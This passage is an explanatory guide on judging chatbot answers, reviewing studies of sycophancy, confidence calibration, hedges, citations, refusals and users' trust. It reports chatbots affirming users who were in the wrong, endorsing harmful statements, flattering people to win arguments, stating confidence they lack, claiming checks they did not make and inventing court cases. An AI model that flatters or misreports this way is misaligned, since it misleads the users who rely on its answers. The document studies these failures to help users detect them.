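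The headline finding is that the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, which is best read as a gap in percentage points. On advice questions, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48 points higher. On Reddit posts where the community had ruled against the writer, the human rate was zero by definition and the models' rate was 51%. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful statements. The figures of 48, 51 and 47 average about 49, and a relative increase over zero would be meaningless. The rates for advice questions and harmful statements leave out answers that took no clear side, and a typical model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions.

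The Reddit figure limits how much a chatbot's approval can tell a user. If the community's verdicts are correct, models tell 51% of people in the wrong that they acted well. Even if models approved of everyone in the right, approval would be just under twice as likely (1/0.51) for someone in the right as for someone in the wrong. A user who thought there was a 50% chance that she was right could raise that to 66% at most after hearing the chatbot approve.

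People are swayed more than that evidence justifies. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns.

After the live chat, participants who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were 10% less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship. Sycophantic replies had larger effects in the imagined conflicts, where they increased participants' sense of being in the right by 43% to 62% and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 21% to 28%. When participants wrote to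 the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

Across the imagined and live conversations, participants' trust in the sycophantic chatbot's ability and integrity was also 6% to 9% higher, and they were 13% more willing to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed them. Because sycophancy can itself increase a user's trust, growing trust is a poor way to judge whether a chatbot is being sycophantic.

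The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite rather than approval making them less so. They also measured what people intended to do, without following up to see who apologised. But the live chat used people's own conflicts and a chatbot about as approving as commercial ones, so it resembles ordinary use more than most studies of this kind.

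### Whether a warm tone persuades

One of the experiments on imagined conflicts also varied the style of the reply. Some participants read a warm, human-like version and others a neutral, machine-like one. Style made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested warmth without agreement. They asked 407 people in Britain to imagine a city planning a flood barrier, where experts recommended setting aside a budget for risks. Participants approved or rejected the budget, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. All the assistants used the same arguments, but half were neutral and half were warm, with greetings, emojis and praise for the question. Half of each kind also explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's own work or hobbies.

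The neutral assistant without analogies reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and so did analogies alone. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. The researchers suggest that the plain assistant may have seemed cold but competent, or that praise and tailoring may have shown that the assistant was trying to persuade. They did not test either explanation. After they adjusted for the answers' length and readability, neither warmth alone nor analogies alone had a significant effect.

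However, neither warmth nor the analogies detectably affected decisions. Among participants who had first approved the budget, the share who switched to rejecting it stayed between 54% and 60%. Warmth didn't detectably raise trust either. The study could have missed small effects, and participants had nothing at stake because the city was invented. They also found the neutral assistants fairly warm, so the study compared fairly warm assistants with warmer ones. It tested only a single conversation, so flattery could still work when a chatbot advises the same person repeatedly.

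The two teams' results are consistent if people respond mainly to being told they are right. The flood assistant never learned what participants had decided, so it could praise their questions but not endorse their judgement. The warm assistants opened every answer with praise, which made it worthless as evidence. But learning to ignore praise and emojis does not protect a user from a neutrally worded paragraph that takes her side. To detect sycophancy, she needs to find out whether the answer depends on her opinion.

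### Three tests for sycophancy

Suppose a woman left her sister's wedding early after an argument. She thinks she was right to go, and she wants to know whether a chatbot's agreement means anything. She can try three things, each in a new conversation:

- withhold her own view: "I left my sister's wedding early after an argument. Was that reasonable?"
- state the opposite view: "I think I was wrong to leave. Was I?"
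- ask as if for a third person: "A friend left her sister's wedding early after an argument. Was that reasonable?"

An example with invented numbers shows why withholding a view should help. Suppose a model answers such questions correctly 80% of the time when it has no hint of the user's opinion. It will then agree with her in 80% of cases where she is right and 20% where she is wrong, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose she states her opinion, and the model switches to her side in half of the cases where it would have disagreed. It then agrees with her in 90% of cases where she is right and 60% where she is wrong, and the ratio falls to 1.5. If she started with even odds of being right, the model's agreement raises the probability to 80% if she withheld her opinion, but only 60% if she stated it. Agreement is weaker evidence whenever a stated opinion sways the model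 in this way.

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions and turned each into statements with the same content, such as "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all the versions, and two models graded the answers for sycophancy. The questions produced almost no sycophancy, and the statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Among the statements, sycophancy was lowest for plain ones, higher for those with "I believe" and highest for those with "I am convinced". Having a model turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

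Part of this gap is built into the grading, because a bare question gives the model little to agree with. The UK AI Security Institute also acknowledges in its web summary of *Ask Don't Tell* that the questions had no clear right answers and that each exchange was a single turn. The study therefore can't show that answers to questions are more accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence, because both their original and their warm models made more errors when the user's message included a wrong belief.

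Chatbots tend to agree with a preference the user has revealed, even if the message ends with a question. Parikh tested 106 models, including some released in autumn 2026, on 20 personal decisions ranging from cat names to job offers. "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" drew 24 points more agreement than the question alone, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. Many newer models agree less with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with a neutral question, but their agreement still rises when the user states the same preference without "right?". Sounding hesitant doesn't prevent sycophancy either, since nearly all models agree more with a tentative "maybe?" than with a confident "right?".

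Users can also reveal their view earlier in the conversation, or through the chatbot's memory of past ones. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) concludes that how developers design context and memory can affect sycophancy. This is a reason to start each test in a new conversation, with memory switched off where the product allows it.

Stating the opposite view is the more revealing test. If the chatbot agrees when the woman says she was right to leave, and agrees again when she says in another conversation that she was wrong, its agreement had a ratio of 1 and she should disregard both answers. If its answer stays the same, she has ruled out only that it was repeating her view. Both answers may still be wrong for another reason, such as a missing fact.

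The comparison works only if the rest of the wording stays the same. On average, the models in Parikh's study said yes to 48% of neutral questions like "Is Luna the better choice?", 31% of questions that named both options, and 71% of questions like "Should I go with Luna?". A model contradicts itself if it calls each of two cat names the better one, but not if it approves both as good enough. Parikh's measurements rely on asking about both options, so the method is sound for detecting agreement, but his study does not show that people who use it at home make better decisions.

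Asking on behalf of a third person has the weakest support. When Dubois and colleagues had models change "I believe" to "the user believes" before answering, sycophancy fell only a little, and by less than when the models were simply told to avoid it. Attributing an opinion to a friend still gives the model an opinion to agree with, so this approach probably helps most when the user leaves the opinion out as well. It also does not protect against other kinds of error. Ibrahim and colleagues reworded their medical questions to be about a relative, and the warm models still made 8.6 points more errors on them. Claiming authority seems to matter little either way, since *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's stated expertise had a negligible effect on sycophancy, while a simply stated opinion drove it.

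Many people try instructions instead. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 8% of discussions among ChatGPT users concerned custom prompts against sycophancy, and some users recommended a colder tone or neutral questions. The evidence on instructions is mixed. *SWAY* (2026) told models not to let the user's premise influence the answer, which left sycophancy unchanged or made it worse. Giving them worked examples of answering independently of the user's assumption brought sycophancy close to zero in most models, though one Claude model overcorrected and began to lean against the user's view.

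In *FIGS*, by contrast, an instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models. But it also made seven of them fail more often to give users validation they deserved, and about half of these new failures were severe. Fair acknowledgement may be part of the help for someone in distress, so keeping their own opinion out of the question is a safer way to get a straight answer than telling the chatbot to put accuracy first.

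## Reading confidence, sources, explanations and refusals

Even when users keep their own opinion out of the question, a chatbot's answer comes with other signals, such as a confidence percentage, an "I'm not sure", a reference to research or a page of reasoning. These are more plausible evidence of reliability than a kind tone, because they concern the answer itself and can change from one answer to the next. Users can often notice when a signal never changes, even if they don't know which answers are right, and can then ignore it.

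### Stated confidence

Most chatbots will state how sure they are as a percentage if a user asks. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. When a well-calibrated chatbot says it is 80% sure, it is right 80% of the time. With perfect calibration, a user would not need a likelihood ratio, because the stated percentage would already be the probability that the answer is right.

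In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of questions to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one set, they told the models a person's sex and an age the person had reached. The models guessed the age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true chance, so the researchers could make the task harder without changing its subject. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

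| Models and task | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 11 models, all question sets (Michael and colleagues) | 88% | 79% |
| The same models, age at death to within one year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Five reasoning models, age at death, all ranges | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| Six ordinary chat models, age at death, all ranges | 66.5% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*) | about 98% | about 82% |

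The models in the first study were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. As questions got harder, their stated confidence fell less than their accuracy, so users should discount the stated percentage most on the hardest questions. This overconfidence is extreme in weak models. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that got 16% to 29% of ten-option exam questions right stated confidence 60 to 78 points above their accuracy.

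GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence averaged 98%, so it can have given at most 4% of its answers a confidence of 50% or below. Since about 18% of its answers were wrong, most of the wrong ones must have come with high confidence. In the same audit, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. A stated confidence of 95% may therefore mean something quite different from one chatbot to another.

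ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score. This takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), squares it and averages the results, so lower is better. An answer given as 90% sure adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among the four options and always states 25%.

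That comparison may make some of the five look worse calibrated than they are. A chatbot that said "60%" every time and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but it would score 0.24 and also do worse than the guesser. However, a perfectly calibrated model's expected score is never above 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test, scored 0.367, so its stated confidence was misleading.

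The imaginary 60% chatbot also shows why calibration is not enough. It gives the same confidence for right and wrong answers, so its confidence cannot help a user decide which ones to believe. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish calibration from *discrimination*, the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence scores assigned at random would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUCs on realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85.

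Users can roughly test whether a chatbot's stated confidence helps separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. They can ask several questions of the kind they care about, some easy and some very hard, and request a confidence percentage each time. If every answer comes back at 95%, the percentages don't help. If they drop on the hard questions, they may show which answers to check first, even if the figures are too high.

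### Hedges and speed

Most people judge a chatbot's confidence from its wording and never ask for a percentage. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about likely errors fails to reach the reader. They recorded the internal confidence of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which is the probability each model computed for its answer. Participants then read the models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared the two using AUC, the chance that a right answer is rated above a wrong one. It was 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence but only 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates.

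In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose with each step. The researchers then kept only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a chatbot that hedges when it is unsure. Readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately, because knowing that an answer was doubtful did not help them find the correct one. Users can treat such a hedge as a cue to check another source, but it helps only if they have one.

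These models are old, but *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) points to a similar problem. The models it tested had well-calibrated internal information about their accuracy, but the confidence they stated was almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate improved calibration four- to sevenfold. Users cannot make that adjustment themselves, so they have to check whether the hedges they see vary. If a chatbot adds "I could be wrong" to everything, the phrase has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

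Early research suggests that the wording of a hedge also matters. *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, by Kellij and Kerstholt, reports that in a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but…" reduced people's confidence in an AI search system, while "It's not clear, but…" seemed to have no effect. In their own experiment, Kellij and Kerstholt showed 606 people a video of a first responder using a chatbot in an emergency. Some participants learned beforehand that the chatbot was about 75% correct, and some of these also saw colours marking its more and less certain statements. The experiment found no effect of this uncertainty information on trust.

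Many participants may have missed the warning. In the groups that received the reliability information, only 48% to 63% later reported receiving it. These groups estimated the chatbot's reliability at about 71% on average, compared with about 69% among people who had received no information. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people ignore a hedge they have noticed.

People also infer confidence from speed. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven experiments, most of which involved spotting a faint pattern in one of two noisy images. Participants who watched a person or a machine choose rated faster choices as more confident. They also rated machines as more confident than people who performed identically, by 54 to 46 on a 100-point scale in the first experiment. The same bias towards machines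 appeared in a quiz about countries' populations, but there was no significant difference when the task was naming the emotion in a face.

The last experiment traced this impression to earlier beliefs. Participants first watched one algorithm perform better than another, then saw the two perform equally well. They still rated the formerly better one as more confident. A chatbot's reputation may make its answers sound more confident than their wording warrants, although none of these experiments used chatbot conversations.

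People tend to slow down when they are unsure, so speed is a reasonable cue to their confidence. A chatbot's delay, however, depends partly on how busy the servers are and how much text it generates before answering. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* describes a study in which 240 participants waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for identical content. Those who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the chatbot more favourably than those who waited 2, apparently because they took the pause for careful thought, although the researchers had set the delays and the pause was no evidence of quality.

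### Sources

A reference to outside evidence is most useful when it leads the user to that evidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from two collections of conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. In 368,644 of them, the chatbot's answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Of these answers, 31.9% appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Appeals to authority and web addresses were almost uncorrelated, so a phrase like "studies show" hardly raises the chance that an answer also contains a link.

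The 31.9% figure is probably too high. In a small manual check, only about two-thirds of the answers the software flagged really appealed to an authority. Correcting for this gives about 21%, still about 16 times the share with a web address. The correction doesn't account for appeals the software missed. The saved conversations may also lack links that users saw. In the records from Perplexity, 39.8% of the answers with citation-like wording had no source attached.

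Users visibly questioned the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 exchanges, by asking for evidence or confirmation or by disputing it. They did so more often when the answer included a web address. The ratio of users who asked for evidence or confirmation to users who carried on was 1.73 times as high after these answers as after others, and the ratio of users who disputed the answer to users who carried on was 1.86 times as high. Links may prompt people to look more closely, or people who care about evidence may ask the kinds of questions that produce links.

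The other 71.3% did not necessarily believe what they read. The transcripts do not record whether anyone clicked a link, rang a pharmacist or looked in a book, so a user who checked elsewhere and was satisfied looks the same in the data as one who never checked. The study also excludes any answer that ended a conversation. The conversations came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to their collection, and who may not be typical users.

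A language model classified the replies. One human reviewer checked samples of the replies it had marked as checking or disputing and agreed with about nine in ten of the labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed. More importantly, Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were right, so their data cannot be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for a link or for the phrase "studies show".

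Experiments suggest that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust even when they support the answer poorly. A source is useful to the extent that someone reads it. To check a source, a user can open the link, confirm that the page comes from the organisation the chatbot named, and find the passage that supports the claim. The passage should also apply to the user's case, since a finding about healthy adults may not hold for a pregnant woman. If the source fails any of these checks, the user should treat the claim as unsourced.

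Even professionals skip these steps. In 2023, a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions that an AI system had invented. Looking up the cases would have shown that they did not exist.

### Explanations, visible reasoning and claimed checks

An explanation can reveal a mistake that the answer alone would not show. Someone who cannot judge whether a loan is a good deal may still notice that the chatbot used the wrong interest rate. But readers may also trust an answer more just because it comes with an explanation.

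Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations from three language models. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and a third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Across the three models, readers were more confident after longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most participants knew little about the subjects. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

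Other research is more mixed. Biswas and Lin cite one study in which explanations increased reliance without helping people and AI perform better together, and another indicating that an explanation's value depends on the effort of using it. Kellij and Kerstholt describe research on automated aids in which seeing the reasoning made people more confident about overriding wrong suggestions, but too much detail made them more likely to assume the machine was right. These findings are compatible if explanations help mainly when checking a step is easier than judging the whole answer. A user can look for such a step to check, perhaps a date, a sum or a symptom. An explanation without checkable steps should not raise confidence in the answer.

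Many chatbots also display "thinking" text before they answer. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants discussed their habits and feelings with a chatbot that displayed emotionally supportive thinking, thinking that emphasised expertise, or no thinking text. The display affected how empathetic and understanding they found the chatbot and how much they trusted it. The study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. The displayed text also does not necessarily show how the model reached its answer.

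Reasoning before answering may still make a model better. In Michael and colleagues' study, reasoning models were much better calibrated on the age-at-death questions than ordinary chat models. But Yona and colleagues cite studies in which longer reasoning led models to invent more facts and to answer more questions that they should have declined. If thinking text appears before every answer, the effect of reasoning, good or bad, belongs in that model's base rate.

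A chatbot can write "I have double-checked" whether or not it has checked anything. The claim becomes useful when the check leaves something to inspect, such as a calculation with its figures or a passage from a page the chatbot has just opened. A user can ask what the chatbot compared the answer with and then look at it. If there is nothing to inspect, the claim should not change how much the user trusts the answer.

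A model that actually rechecks its answer may also repeat its first mistake. Yona and colleagues discuss an attempt to train models to confess. The models learned to admit intentional safety violations, but the training did not extend to invented facts. Yona and colleagues argue that this is because a model cannot report an error if nothing in its internal state distinguishes that error from a fact.

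### Refusals and disclaimers

People usually take a refusal as a failure to help, but it can make a chatbot's other answers more credible if the chatbot declines mainly when it would be wrong. Suppose the selective chatbot described earlier faces 1,000 harder questions, of which it would get 70% right if it answered them all. It still withholds half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones:

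| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible answers | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Answers withheld | 35 | 150 | 19% |
| Answers given | 665 | 150 | 82% |

If the chatbot had withheld the same number of answers at random, 70% of the rest would still be right. Accuracy rises to 82% only because the chatbot declines questions it is more likely to get wrong. The table also shows why it is risky to press a chatbot until it gives in. An answer this one first withheld has only a 19% chance of being right.

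Real models would be unlikely to match this selectivity easily. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the invented chatbot needs an AUC of about 0.88, which is above the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues report. With an AUC of 0.79, the average in one study they cite, a chatbot that withheld half of its wrong answers would also withhold about 13% of its right ones. Users would lose 89 right answers instead of 35, and about 80% of the answers they received would be right.

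Stricter error targets mean discarding far more correct answers. In a simulation with an AUC of 0.71, Yona and colleagues found that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. They argue that developers are often unwilling to accept this loss, and most leading models rarely declined to answer on a test of factual questions. A chatbot's willingness to answer is therefore usually weak evidence that it is right.

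Chatbots may also refuse for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench*, most refusals were on questions about specific words in well-known books, which the models usually declined because of copyright. Similarly, a chatbot may refuse to discuss a drug because of its developer's policy, even if it would have answered correctly. Such refusals don't make its other answers more credible.

A user can test whether a chatbot declines to answer when it lacks information by asking something it could not know. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on a particular day. A more realistic test is to leave an essential fact out of an ordinary question, such as "Is it safe to take two of these tablets?" without naming the tablets. A chatbot that says yes has failed, but the test is easy, and a chatbot that declines may still answer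 confidently when the gap in its information is less obvious.

Disclaimers are usually less informative than refusals. Michael and colleagues quote the standing notice to ChatGPT users, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." This is good advice, but it appears with right and wrong answers alike, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The same is true of "I'm not a doctor" if it appears in every answer about health. (A chatbot's claim to be a licensed doctor is false.) A disclaimer is more useful when it identifies the missing information, as in "I can't tell whether it is broken without an X-ray", because the user then knows what to get.

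Users seem to react to disclaimers. In Biswas and Lin's data, the ratio of users who asked for support to users who carried on was 1.47 times as high after an answer with a disclaimer as after one without. The ratio of users who disputed the answer to users who carried on was 1.67 times as high. If chatbots add disclaimers regardless of accuracy, users apply this extra scrutiny to right and wrong answers alike.

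### Clarifying questions

Asking the user for a missing fact is the form of cooperation most closely tied to reliability, because the user's answer can change the advice. It also suggests that the chatbot is not simply answering for the most common case.

Even so, answers that follow a clarifying question may be less accurate on average than answers that don't. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gets 90% of simple questions right without asking anything. It gets 50% of complicated ones right if it answers at once, and 80% if it first asks for the missing fact. If it asks only when a question is complicated, the answers that follow are right 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the rest, even though asking has raised their accuracy from 50%. To judge whether asking helps, users should compare these answers with immediate answers to the same questions, not with answers to easier ones.

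The benefit depends on the model using what the user tells it, which ChatGPT failed to do in the Eve Appeal's tests. A user can test this by answering the same clarifying question differently in two separate conversations, for example by saying in one that she takes blood thinners and in the other that she doesn't. If the advice is identical when the fact ought to matter, that suggests the model ignored her reply. If the advice changes, the model has at least used the reply, though perhaps not correctly. An explanation of why the fact matters gives her something specific to ask a pharmacist.

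A chatbot may ask several sensible questions and still miss the one the answer depends on, so it also helps users to consider what it didn't ask. Asking "What else would you need to know to answer this properly?" may reveal the missing question, but the reply comes from the same model and may omit it again.

### Asking again

Asking a chatbot the same question again can provide evidence of its confidence, because it generates each answer afresh and partly at random. If the model gives one answer a high probability, that answer will keep coming back, while a guess is more likely to change. Yona and colleagues propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again.

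Researchers have turned this idea into a measure called semantic entropy, which captures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies over repeated attempts. The study with the average AUC of 0.79 used this measure, averaging across 30 combinations of model and task. Its result is well above the 0.59 to 0.60 that Steyvers and colleagues' readers achieved from a single explanation, although the models and questions differed. Someone who asks three times at home is using the same kind of evidence, but will get a cruder result than the researchers did.

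Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time. When its first answer is right, it gives the same answer on all three attempts in 80% of cases, and when its first answer is wrong, it does so in 35%. Three matching answers then have a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 and raise the chance that the answer is right from 70% to 84%. If the answers differ, the ratio is about 0.31, and the chance that the first answer is right falls to 42%. With these invented numbers, disagreement is the stronger evidence, so asking again is often most useful when it gives the user a reason to stop relying on the answer.

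As with the tests for sycophancy, each attempt needs a new conversation and the same neutral wording. Asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation tests something different, because the earlier answer and the user's doubt may lead the model to repeat or change its answer for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The user should compare the answers on what would affect her decision, such as whether to see a doctor today or what dose to take, rather than on their wording.

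Agreement among a chatbot's repeated answers is weaker evidence than agreement among independent advisers, because every answer comes from one model with the same training. Yona and colleagues point to research on confident errors, which a model is likely to repeat. Asking again also cannot supply a fact that was missing the first time. If Tierney had asked ChatGPT ten times whether he had cancer, it might have answered each time that cancer was unlikely.

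## Judging a chatbot by its past answers

Every calculation so far has started from a base rate, and the most direct way to estimate one is to count how many of a chatbot's earlier answers were right. Most users do this informally, adjusting their trust in a chatbot based on how well it has served them.

Judging a chatbot by its past answers can work when mistakes show up right away. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), one participant used a model "without doubt" for questions about the syntax of SQL, a language for querying databases, after repeatedly seeing it answer them well. If the syntax is wrong, the database rejects the query within seconds. People learn much less from past answers when they can't find out which ones were right.

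### Advisers with a known record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again.

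The adviser was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth). The researchers told it to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In the first four rounds it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth round it always disagreed with the participant, and the table shows the share of participants who then adopted its answer.

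| Experiment | Told the right answer after each round? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5 as adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment gives the cleanest comparison because it randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. With feedback, 67% followed the model that had always been right and 21% followed the one that had been wrong all four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance, so there was no clear sign that the wrong answers made students less likely to follow the model.

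The last question in this experiment was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the model argued for the wrong answer. The 67% who followed the previously helpful model were therefore misled too, and its good record had made them easier to mislead. The feedback had shown them that two of their own confident answers were wrong, so it was reasonable to defer to a model with a perfect record. But the record was short (someone guessing between two options has a 1 in 16 chance of getting four in a row right), and the model switched to wrong advice without warning.

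Feedback reduced reliance on an inaccurate model but didn't always end it. The first experiment ended with a question the participant felt unsure about, and 61% followed a model that had already been wrong four times, even though participants rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. In the second experiment, participants without feedback suspected that the always-wrong model had made more mistakes than the always-right one, yet they followed both about 90% of the time.

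People also didn't need good experiences with a model before they relied on it. In the fourth experiment, participants who disagreed with GPT-5 in the first round ended up adopting its answer 83% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models starts high and is lost rather than gained, which makes feedback about mistakes especially important.

### Human advisers, truth and flattery

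In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. Across all rounds, people ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when it came from the model and 65% when it came from a human. A perfect record helped the model much more than it helped the human, whose small gain could be due to chance.

This doesn't mean people would believe a chatbot over a doctor, because the human advisers were ordinary participants arguing for an assigned answer, often about subjects they knew little about. Their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the model's. The researchers also didn't tell participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI, although 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI.

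True answers had only a weak advantage. In the first and last rounds across the four experiments, models persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with them when they argued for the truth and 71% when they argued for a falsehood. Being convinced therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.14 as evidence that an answer is true, which raises a 50% chance to 53%. The gap was estimated at about 17 percentage points among people who had been 90% sure of their first answer, but only about 1 point among those who had been 50% sure. People who ask for advice are usually closer to the second group.

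The researchers also had a model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. A model's odds of winning the argument were about 2.5 times as high when its opening message flattered the participant, and no other opening tactic predicted success. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so people who were already easier to persuade may have attracted more of it. Yazan and colleagues did randomly assign warmth, including praise, in their flood-barrier experiment, and found that it made an assistant no more persuasive.

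Other limits affect how far these results apply to ordinary use. The models were wrong on purpose and argued as persuasively as they could, whereas a chatbot that errs by accident may leave more clues. The questions were quiz puzzles, participants earned nothing for accuracy, and each person had only five short conversations in one sitting. The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university. The fourth recruited a broader group of adults but always gave feedback. Someone asking about her own chest pain may think harder than a student earning course credit, or may want reassurance so badly that she thinks less. Either way, if right and wrong answers look alike to her, she won't learn which kind she is getting by seeing more of them.

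### Why outcomes teach so little

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory may come late, have several possible causes or never arrive. Feedback in health, money and counselling has all of these problems.

Most minor symptoms go away whatever anyone advises. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people with a certain kind of symptom have a serious illness, and a chatbot tells all 1,000 not to worry. It is right 99% of the time, although it misses every serious case. A user who asks it about 20 such symptoms has an 82% chance of never getting a wrong answer. Its record with her reflects how rare serious illness is and gives her no evidence about whether the chatbot can detect it. To judge that, she would need to know what it told people who were seriously ill.

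The advice also affects which of the chatbot's mistakes she discovers. If it sends her to a doctor unnecessarily, she learns of the false alarm that week, but if it tells her to stay at home with something that needed treatment, she may not find out for months, as happened to Tierney. A user who judges by her own experience may therefore see more false alarms than missed illnesses and start to discount the warnings.

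Luck makes it hard to judge a chatbot's financial advice by its results. A fund that the chatbot recommended may rise because the whole market rose, and a sensible plan may fail because the user lost her job. Some answers can be checked quickly, such as a monthly loan payment that the user can compare with her bank statement, but a correct payment figure is little evidence that taking out the loan was wise.

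Counselling gives the least feedback, because nobody can see how things would have gone without the advice. The user may feel relief as soon as the conversation ends, and it is easy to mistake this for proof that the advice was sound, even though bad advice can also bring relief.

### Trust that carries over to other tasks

Even accurate feedback can mislead if the user applies it to the wrong kind of question. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 Americans work with a simulated assistant that corrected grammar, planned day trips and answered questions about pictures, with its accuracy fixed at 30%, 60% and 90% respectively. Participants did ten trials of each task, in varying order, and saw the correct answer every time.

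Participants who rated the assistant's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task expected it to be about 3 points more accurate at the start of the next. The researchers count this as an error, because a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard is rather strict, since the same assistant performed all three tasks, and someone who has never seen it plan a trip could reasonably treat its accuracy on grammar as a weak clue to how well it plans one. The clue was worthless here only because the researchers had set the assistant's accuracy separately for each task.

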